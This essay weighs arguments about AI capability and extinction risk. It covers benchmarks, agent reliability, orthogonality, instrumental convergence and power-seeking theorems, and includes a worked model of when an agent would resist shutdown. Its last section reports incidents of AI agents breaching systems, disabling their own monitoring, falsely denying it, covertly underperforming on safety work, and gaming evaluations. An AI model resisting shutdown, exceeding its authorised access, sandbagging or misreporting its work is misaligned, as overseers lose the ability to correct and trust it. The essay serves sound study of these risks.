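In his September letter, Pinker argues that the usual doom scenarios wrongly treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and finally to superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. A pocket calculator divides faster than any mathematician, but improving its division would not enable it to read a map.

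Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that his argument needs no deeper theory. He adds that Pinker himself has written about the best evidence for treating intelligence as one quantity, the general factor, or *g*. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. The general factor is a single score for each person that accounts for as much of this shared variation as possible.

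A small invented example shows how it works. Five AI models take three tests:

| Model | Translation | Verse | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The average on each test is 3. Subtracting it from each score gives −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for translation, and −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2 for verse. Multiplying each model's two results and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. If the two tests ranked the models identically, the sum would be 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. The same steps give 0.8 for translation and forecasting, and 0.7 for verse and forecasting. Because all three correlations are high, one well-chosen score per model accounts for about 84% of the variation in the table.

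Alexander reports that researchers have found such a factor in rats, in primates and across animal species, and that it may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. He says AI also has such a factor. From GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number, relies on a similar idea.

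A general factor doesn't show that there is one underlying ability, though. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic all correlate strongly because all three increase with age. Later AI models have more computing power, data and engineering behind them than earlier ones, so nearly everything they do improves at once. Separate mechanisms that the same companies improved over the same years would produce the correlations Alexander describes, so his evidence is compatible with Pinker's picture of the mind.

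A better test is whether other abilities improve when training concentrates on a few, and the evidence on this is mixed. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, so it could have missed an acceleration there.

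Forecasting results suggest broader capability. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Forecasting elections and wars takes something like judgement about an open world, and general models seem to have picked up most of it without a forecasting company's special methods. But ordinary forecasting questions have definite answers on known dates, and nobody yet knows how well the skill extends to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Planning relies mostly on conditional questions, because choosing between actions means predicting what each would lead to.

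A further problem, which matters more for the threat premise, is that correlations between abilities don't measure how far each ability is from the human level. Suppose that every new generation of models gains 20 points in both mathematics and vision, and that the first generation is 20 points below the best people in mathematics and 80 points below them in vision. The two abilities correlate perfectly, yet models match the best people in mathematics after one more generation and in vision after four. A general factor among AI models is therefore a reason to expect their weak abilities to keep improving, but it isn't evidence of how far below people those abilities are now.

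Differences between the leading models are much smaller than that. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks Epoch's index down by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind it in software engineering. At the recent rate of progress, models gain three points in roughly two and a half months. A single number therefore works fairly well for comparing AI models with each other, but badly for comparing them with people. Alexander is right that the next models will be better at most things, but Pinker is also right that placing mice, humans and machines on a single scale hides where the machines are weak.

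### Tests and work

Benchmarks tend to make AI look more capable than it is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons: designers often calibrate benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Epoch AI tried to avoid these problems by testing models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use ordinary tools. In an earlier attempt in February, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI, which failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average.

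*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October. OpenAI's new model scored about five points higher than its predecessor on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, the index failed to predict how the new model would perform on Epoch's work tasks, though these tasks come from one small organisation.

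Even 82% may overstate how useful the work was. A report that meets four fifths of the criteria but misses the main finding is less than four fifths as useful as a sound one, because someone has to discover what is wrong with it. Still, the score rose 17 points between two Claude models in a matter of weeks, which doesn't look like a plateau.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The standard for a good philosophical argument has to come from human opinion, so some of that shortfall may be a difference of taste. Taste is less likely to explain the poor results on test design, because METR builds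 such tests itself and knows what it needs.

Yet METR also rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems at odds with the finding that no design was useful, though presumably a design can be competent without being worth the time to run. The ratings have improved, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to measure how fast, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

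OpenAI's internal results vary greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives a success rate of 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Programming is supposed to be one of AI's strongest areas, but even "good at programming" is too broad a description of these systems.

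### High averages and weak floors

People who rely on a system care about its worst performance as well as its average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups easy questions into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Given several chances, the best five models got at least one right answer in every family. When they had to be right every time, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the two measures was 80 percentage points.

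So the best models can answer these questions but don't always do so. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time and twenty in a row 54% of the time. The questions are also unusually awkward, since Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five older models had got it wrong at least once. People's attention lapses too, so they wouldn't be perfectly consistent either.

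Small error rates add up when an agent carries out a long plan. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and any failure ruins the plan, a 100-step plan succeeds about 5% of the time. But an agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective failure rate of 0.3% per step and completes the same plan 74% of the time. The ability to recover matters more here than a slightly better success rate, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that testers should measure this ability in any system that acts on the outside world.

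The fullest study of the subject is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it cope with faulty tools and reworded instructions?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its success?
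- Safety: how often does it break the rules it was given, and how much harm does that do?

Rabanser's team then ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as multi-step research on the web. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. Overall reliability improved only a little in two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models became better at judging their chances of success and broke fewer rules, but their consistency hardly changed. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

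The formula for consistency explains some of the disappointing result. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. When a model improves from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five, its consistency on that task therefore falls from 1 to 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability, and it does show whether a user can know what to expect. It is misleading for judging how dangerous a system might be, because an agent that always fails is the safest kind.

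The study also covers only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and leaves out the newest models. It is still good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically keep pace with ability. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### Are real horizons 33 times shorter?

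Naam tries to measure the gap between models' performance on tests and at work. He converts a model's score on Epoch's index into the time horizon it would be expected to show on METR's tests at 80% success, then divides that by the 80% horizon its developer found on its own employees' work. The horizon based on the index is 33 times the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The OpenAI data come from the company's November report on its research, and the Google data come from a model card for a version of Gemini 4.

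In another chart, Naam puts the best model's benchmark horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. That implies OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. That result is hard to reconcile with a forecast that AI will soon complete projects that take people years.

According to Newsroom America, even OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original task set, so the direction of the gap is hardly in dispute. Its size is much less certain, because the two time horizons measure different things.

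The 80% threshold matters most. METR's original tasks all have a clear test of success, whereas employees sometimes ask for things that are ambiguous or impossible. Suppose 15% of real requests fail for these reasons, regardless of their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others. On a success curve like GPT-5's, that cuts the 80% horizon almost sixfold but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam's critics have raised the issue of impossible tasks with him, but nobody can say how much of the 33 these tasks explain without knowing how common they are.

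The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests that OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is around two hours. In METR's tests, recent models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, which is about 20 times as long. That gap is large, but smaller than the 33-fold gap at the higher threshold, as one would expect if many failures had little to do with a task's length.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR times people who are new to a project, so the same work can count as longer in its tests than inside a company. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in human times gives a rough idea of the size of this difference. It can't explain the gap alone, but it would multiply with the effect of impossible tasks.

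A horizon 33 times shorter does not mean 33 times less ability. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the same is true of work inside the companies, a slight improvement in the agents could move an 80% horizon from 12 minutes to nearly 30, shrinking the gap in horizons by more than half.

Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This is a more serious problem for those forecasts, because a constant error in measuring task length wouldn't affect growth. But a change in the tasks would, and OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If October's two-hour tasks were harder than June's, a steady success rate would hide real progress. Four months is also a short period for judging a trend.

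Some critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's data. Claude's lead in Epoch AI's trial partly supports this, but METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic concerns only well-specified tasks. Naam asks Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's, which would do much to settle the question.

Horizons can also understate what AI does. Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. These jobs have unusually clear specifications, and a programmer can check each part as it is finished. The same generation of AI can therefore complete months of precisely specified work and fail at a vague request that would take an employee an afternoon. Naam is right that no one should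 read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can hand to an AI, but his ratio depends too much on the 80% threshold to serve as a correction factor.

### Which missing abilities would block a threat?

A missing ability would block a threat only while the system had no way around it and further training didn't supply it. Otherwise it would delay the threat, perhaps for a long time. Poor vision is a weak safeguard because a system that acts through computers gets most of its information as text and numbers, and a person or another program can describe pictures to it. Clumsy hands are a bigger obstacle, at least if the system is to operate without people.

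Inconsistency hardly hinders an agent that can keep retrying, but it is a real obstacle to plans that must stay secret. An agent searching for a flaw in a bank's software loses little when an attempt fails. If each attempt has an even chance of success and the attempts are independent, seven attempts give it a 99% chance of finding one. But an agent with a 3% chance of exposing itself at each step of a secret plan would have a 95% chance of exposure within 100 steps. While agents remain this erratic, people have a good chance of catching one that is working against them over weeks or months, provided that someone is watching and takes the evidence seriously.

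Unreliability offers only limited protection. It makes accidents more likely, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. It also doesn't stop companies from using agents widely, since a programmer, for example, can check an assistant's code before running it. Customers want dependable agents, so developers have good reason to make them more reliable. But a more reliable agent isn't necessarily safer because, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, it can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its users never wanted.

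Good judgement is the ability whose absence would most plausibly block a threat. An agent that stuck with its first attempt, as models tended to do in Epoch AI's trial, would be a bad strategist against people who were adapting to it. Running it faster or making more copies wouldn't help much, because the copies would tend to make the same mistake. But people directing the system could supply the missing judgement, so the obstacle applies mainly to a system acting on its own.

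Whether AI will continue to lack judgement depends on how well its skills transfer from work that a computer can mark to work that it can't. Nobody can practise seizing a country thousands of times and learn from the score, so people who have seized one relied on what they had learned from armies, political parties and ordinary dealings with others. If AI can generalise in a similar way, it will develop judgement later than mathematical skill, but without a separate breakthrough. If it can't, it could go on breaking records in science and programming for many years while still depending on people to decide what is worth doing.

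The progress in forecasting, the better ratings for test design and the jump in Claude's scores on Epoch AI's work all suggest a delay rather than a permanent block. They are weak evidence of how long the delay will last, because the forecasts had definite answers, the ratings cover one kind of task, and none of the three involved an opponent.

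## Why would a more capable agent be a danger to people?

The usual short answer is about gorillas. They are far stronger than humans, yet their survival as a species depends on what humans do to their forests. Bostrom used them as an example in a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR. He said that intelligence accounts for people's power over other animals, and that machines with more of it could be "very powerful relative to us". As an argument from analogy, this runs:

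1. Humans are more intelligent than gorillas.
2. For that reason, the fate of gorillas depends on humans.
3. Machines more intelligent than humans would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas.
4. Therefore, the fate of humans would depend on the machines.

The comparison with gorillas shows how a more capable agent could endanger others without malice. Few people have anything against gorillas, but people clear the forests where gorillas live to make farmland. Humans also dominate mammals more broadly. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, reports that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals. It attributes this dominance to intelligence, since people aren't especially strong or fast.

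Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison makes listeners imagine being helpless without identifying which capacities would put them in the gorilla's place. He thinks anyone making a proper argument would have to explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. He also complains that calling a system "smarter" conflates being better at a task with being generally more intelligent, and then with being able to pursue a future of its own choosing.

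Brock is largely right. An unarmed human alone in the forest would lose to a gorilla, however clever the human was. People gained power over gorillas through language, tools, cooperation in large groups and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. AI systems already have much of that knowledge, and developers can run thousands of copies at once, but the systems own nothing and have no bodies. People also have the chance to train AI systems, test them and switch off the ones that behave badly, which gorillas never had with the first humans.

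Even if the gorilla analogy held, it would show only that people's fate depended on the machines, which might protect them, as humans pay rangers to protect gorillas. Showing a danger also requires a reason to think a powerful machine would act against people's interests. For this, the modern argument relies on two theses about goals that Bostrom set out in 2012.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

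The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Bostrom defends the thesis for intelligence defined as skill at finding means to an end. If he is right, a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would not necessarily be wise enough to avoid hurting people.

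Bales and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept the thesis for skill at finding means to a goal but think that only a richer kind of intelligence would threaten humanity. A system with that richer intelligence could reflect on its goals and change them. It would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales and colleagues answer that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Seeking coherence also wouldn't necessarily make a system kind, since it could resolve conflicts among its goals by dropping the humane ones.

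The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. These subgoals usually include staying in operation, gathering resources, self-improvement and freedom from interference. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers to search for proofs. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet, and everyone on it, into computers.

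In November 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the goal in Minsky's example, without taking over the planet's resources. This is only weak evidence against the thesis, because Claude worked under a mathematician's guidance and the proof turned out not to need a planet's worth of computing. But it shows that a very hard goal isn't enough to produce the behaviour Minsky imagined. An agent has a reason to seize resources only if it lacks something it needs and seizing resources is the best way to get it.

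An objection to one of the listed subgoals need not apply to the others. Bales and colleagues cite Peter Salib, who argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor, which would be its own version of the alignment problem. They also cite Dmitri Gallow, who finds only some of the proposed subgoals plausible. An agent whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for any of them, which is why the thesis covers a wide variety of goals rather than all goals.

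### A small example

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on. If it accepts, it ends up in the outcome "off". If it stays on, it can choose between outcomes A and B. It cares only about where it ends up, and nobody knows how it ranks the three outcomes. There are six possible rankings, with 3 as the best outcome:

| Off | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Accept shutdown |
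| 3 | 1 | 2 | Accept shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, choose A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, choose A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, choose B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, choose B |

Suppose an agent can either be shut down or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to rank "off", A and B, and staying on is better in four of them. The agent has no survival instinct, and "off" is as likely as A or B to be its favourite. Staying on is better more often because it leads to two possible outcomes instead of one. If it led to 99, shutdown would be best in only 1% of rankings.

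The example also gives a way to measure power. Let each outcome have a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that is off gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between A and B gets the higher of two random values, which is 2/3 on average. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state along these lines, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

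POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

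### What the theorem proves

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. In their proof, they compare what the agent can do after each of two actions. If the possibilities after the second action contain a copy of those after the first, with different states in the same roles, then any goal that favours the first action has a counterpart that favours the second. In the example, exchanging the values of "off" and A turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on.

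"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep a range of options available. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions also make it optimal to head for larger sets of possible final states. The result depends only on the structure of the environment, so it answers critics who say that the idea of machines seeking power comes from treating them like people.

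However, the theorem assumes that the number of states and actions is finite and that the agent behaves optimally, which no real AI system does. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When rewards in different states are independent and follow the same distribution, an agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to prefer either of two next states, however many options lie beyond them.

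The word "most" refers to a count of possible goals, but developers don't pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that if the only rewarded state is the one in which the agent is off, that state has the most power by their own measure. A developer who could reliably give an agent such a goal would not need to worry about the theorem's result. The agent in the small example also harms nobody by staying on, because its world contains nobody else. An agent's preference for keeping its options open threatens people only if they stand in the way of those options.

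Later work relaxed the requirement that the agent be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many decision procedures that someone can point at different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies it to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power for most reward functions "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

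Turner's prediction applies only insofar as a system maximises its training reward. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rohin Shah and others trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept picking them up in places without monsters, where this wasted effort. The system was not maximising its training reward in the new setting, so the prediction didn't strictly apply to it. This is hardly comforting, because the system instead pursued something nobody had asked for.

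### Why more capability makes it worse

So far, staying on has cost the agent nothing. In practice, an agent that resists shutdown may fail, and its developers may retrain it or delete it. Let resistance cost an amount c, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the outcomes. If staying on leads to n outcomes with random values, the share of goals for which resistance is worthwhile is

(1 − c) − (1 − c^(n+1))/(n + 1)

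| Cost of resisting | 2 outcomes | 99 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 49% |

These figures are shares of randomly drawn goals, not forecasts about real systems, but they show why capability matters. A weak agent has few options and little chance of resisting successfully, so for most goals its best policy is to cooperate. A more capable agent can do more with its freedom and loses less by resisting, so its best policy could change from obedience to resistance even if its goal stayed the same. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, which is one reason the theory is hard to test.

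The table also gives some reason for optimism. If developers can use monitoring and quick correction to ensure that an agent would lose a lot by resisting, cooperation remains the best policy for many agents with the wrong goals. It is a separate question whether they could do this with a system far more capable than people.

### Does an AI system want anything?

One objection is that arguments about an AI's goals assume that machines have desires. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to rely on this objection. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls an unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025. His main argument at the time was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear it had any.

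By October 2026 Gowers had come to regard his earlier objections as "layer-1 arguments", which people think of when they first consider a subject and which already have well-known rejoinders. He compares them to points that climate change deniers repeat even though anyone could find the answers in seconds. He is still too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, and he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

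A well-known reply is that the argument only needs AI to have goals in the sense that the chess engine Stockfish does. Brock accepts this distinction, although he thinks consciousness matters a great deal to intelligence. He adds that a system's resistance to interruption doesn't prove that anything inside it fears death. That is a good reason not to pity the system, but its resistance is still just as much of a problem.

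*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, states the objection better. It accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. The book's position is that AI has no wants of its own, but that people can still reason about it as if it did. Such reasoning is useful when it predicts behaviour. It works very well for the chess engine Stockfish, but less well for a chatbot that argues for or against a policy depending on who is asking.

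The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who co-wrote the paper on burdens of proof with Pigliucci, adds in *What Does AI Want?* that knowing how neural networks work doesn't make someone an expert on what it means for a system to have goals or interests. Psychologists and biologists have studied that question in evolved creatures, and he warns that without their knowledge, people will project their own nature onto digital systems that don't exist yet. His warning also applies to optimists, because anyone who expects machines to stay passive is guessing at the nature of those same future systems.

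So the objection that AI has no feelings fails, but AI may also lack lasting goals, which is a more serious reason for doubt. A system that adopts whatever aim its latest instructions suggest is unlikely to spend years working against humanity. This is becoming less reassuring, however, because companies are training agents to finish tasks that take a skilled person a week, and an agent can't do that unless it keeps pursuing the same result through many setbacks.

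### Dominance as an instinct and as a means

Pinker and LeCun have long argued that the fear of AI confuses intelligence with a drive for dominance. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes Pinker as saying that doomsday stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal, and asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. Ten years later, in his September letter, Pinker still called most doom scenarios preposterous. His first example was an AI that makes paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material.

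In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. People easily assume that intelligence and dominance go together because humans come from a line of often violent primates, for whom intelligence was a key to social dominance. But female Asian elephants, which are also intelligent, live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. LeCun and Zador add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

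Most of this agrees with Bostrom, since saying that intelligence doesn't supply the goal means accepting the orthogonality thesis, or something very close to it. Pinker and Bostrom disagree about instrumental convergence. Readers who admire Pinker's books expressed surprise on the Alignment Forum page *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he could argue about AI for years without showing any familiarity with the idea. Their complaint is fair, because an agent can seek power for its usefulness without enjoying it, and the small example about shutdown doesn't rely on any hormonal drive.

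LeCun and Zador's conclusion also depends on the words "we set". If developers could reliably give a system the goal they intended, there would be no alignment problem. The system that kept collecting shields pursued a goal its developers never set. But Pinker and LeCun are right to distinguish a drive for dominance from seeking power as a means, a difference their critics tend to neglect. An animal with a drive for dominance seeks rank whether or not it needs it, whereas an agent that seeks power only as a means will stop when it has enough for its purpose, which may be very soon if the purpose is modest.

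Another reply is that AI does undergo selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as the paper, discusses an argument by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He thinks that competition between companies and between militaries will favour selfish systems, as competition in nature favours selfish creatures. Whether it does depends on what the competition rewards. Dog breeders also used selection, and they produced animals that mostly do as people ask. Companies whose customers want helpful assistants are in a similar position, but an army that needs to win a war may not be. Bales and colleagues point out that people could also deliberately give a system the goal of gaining power, in which case selection would not be needed to produce it.

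### What present systems do

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about its own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the company had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

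In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says of these incidents that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blames their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which he calls leaky and horribly designed, and he considers such incidents totally preventable. Like the standard argument, his explanation doesn't require the agents to want power. He may well be right about the sandboxes, but OpenAI presumably didn't want its agents to break into another company. If they were only doing what it had asked, this was still misalignment, as with the boat that circled for points.

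*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

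OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the problems reportedly included more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is evidence for both sides. OpenAI found the problems before release, so people can detect at least some misalignment and act on it. But the company was trying to make its next model both more capable and well behaved, and it produced one that behaved worse.

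OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when they were presented as safety research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, so the company compared its work on matched tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when they described it as safety research, and it didn't disclose that it was holding back. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

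This case is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents do exactly what people ask, but it doesn't look like a bid for power either. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. It's better for a model to have scruples, but nobody had decided that this one should act on its doubts in secret. If training can unintentionally produce hidden resistance for good reasons, it might also do so for bad ones.

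However, present models do what people ask most of the time, and Barnett and colleagues' point about the millions of everyday users still holds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, only 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated. But this good behaviour was fragile, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

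*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. This makes good scores harder to interpret, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

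Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the 19 published cases. OpenAI's agents presumably carried out an enormous number of tasks, which would make the rate tiny, but METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found gaps in how the company was monitoring its agents that summer, so OpenAI may have missed some cases. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk but puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). These opinions are consistent if the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet.

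### From "could have harmful goals" to "will by default"

According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't fix a system's goals. This almost completely supports the claim that a highly capable system could have goals that conflict with people's interests. It gives no support to the claim that such a system will have harmful goals by default if developers keep using methods like today's, because the thesis concerns which goals are possible, not how common harmful ones would be.

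Instrumental convergence suggests that if a capable system has a lasting goal that gives little weight to people, it will often have a reason to take resources they need and to resist correction. This makes the default outcome more worrying, because a goal that is merely indifferent to people, rather than hateful, might be enough to make the system dangerous. But the thesis doesn't show that training will produce goals that are lasting and ambitious enough to have this effect. An agent that wants to finish a report by Friday, and counts an order to stop as part of its job, has little reason to seize resources or resist correction. Even an ambitious agent might do better to buy what it needs than to fight for it.

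Neither thesis specifies which goals training produces, and Bales and colleagues think both sides of the debate should pay more attention to this. Human intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain the goals of real systems, so a count of all possible goals may be a poor guide to them. Gallow's sceptical results have the same weakness as the alarming ones, since they also depend on the assumption that an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. When Bostrom wrote in 2012, nobody knew how developers would build highly capable systems, so it was reasonable to start with the whole range of possible goals, but developers now have real models to study.

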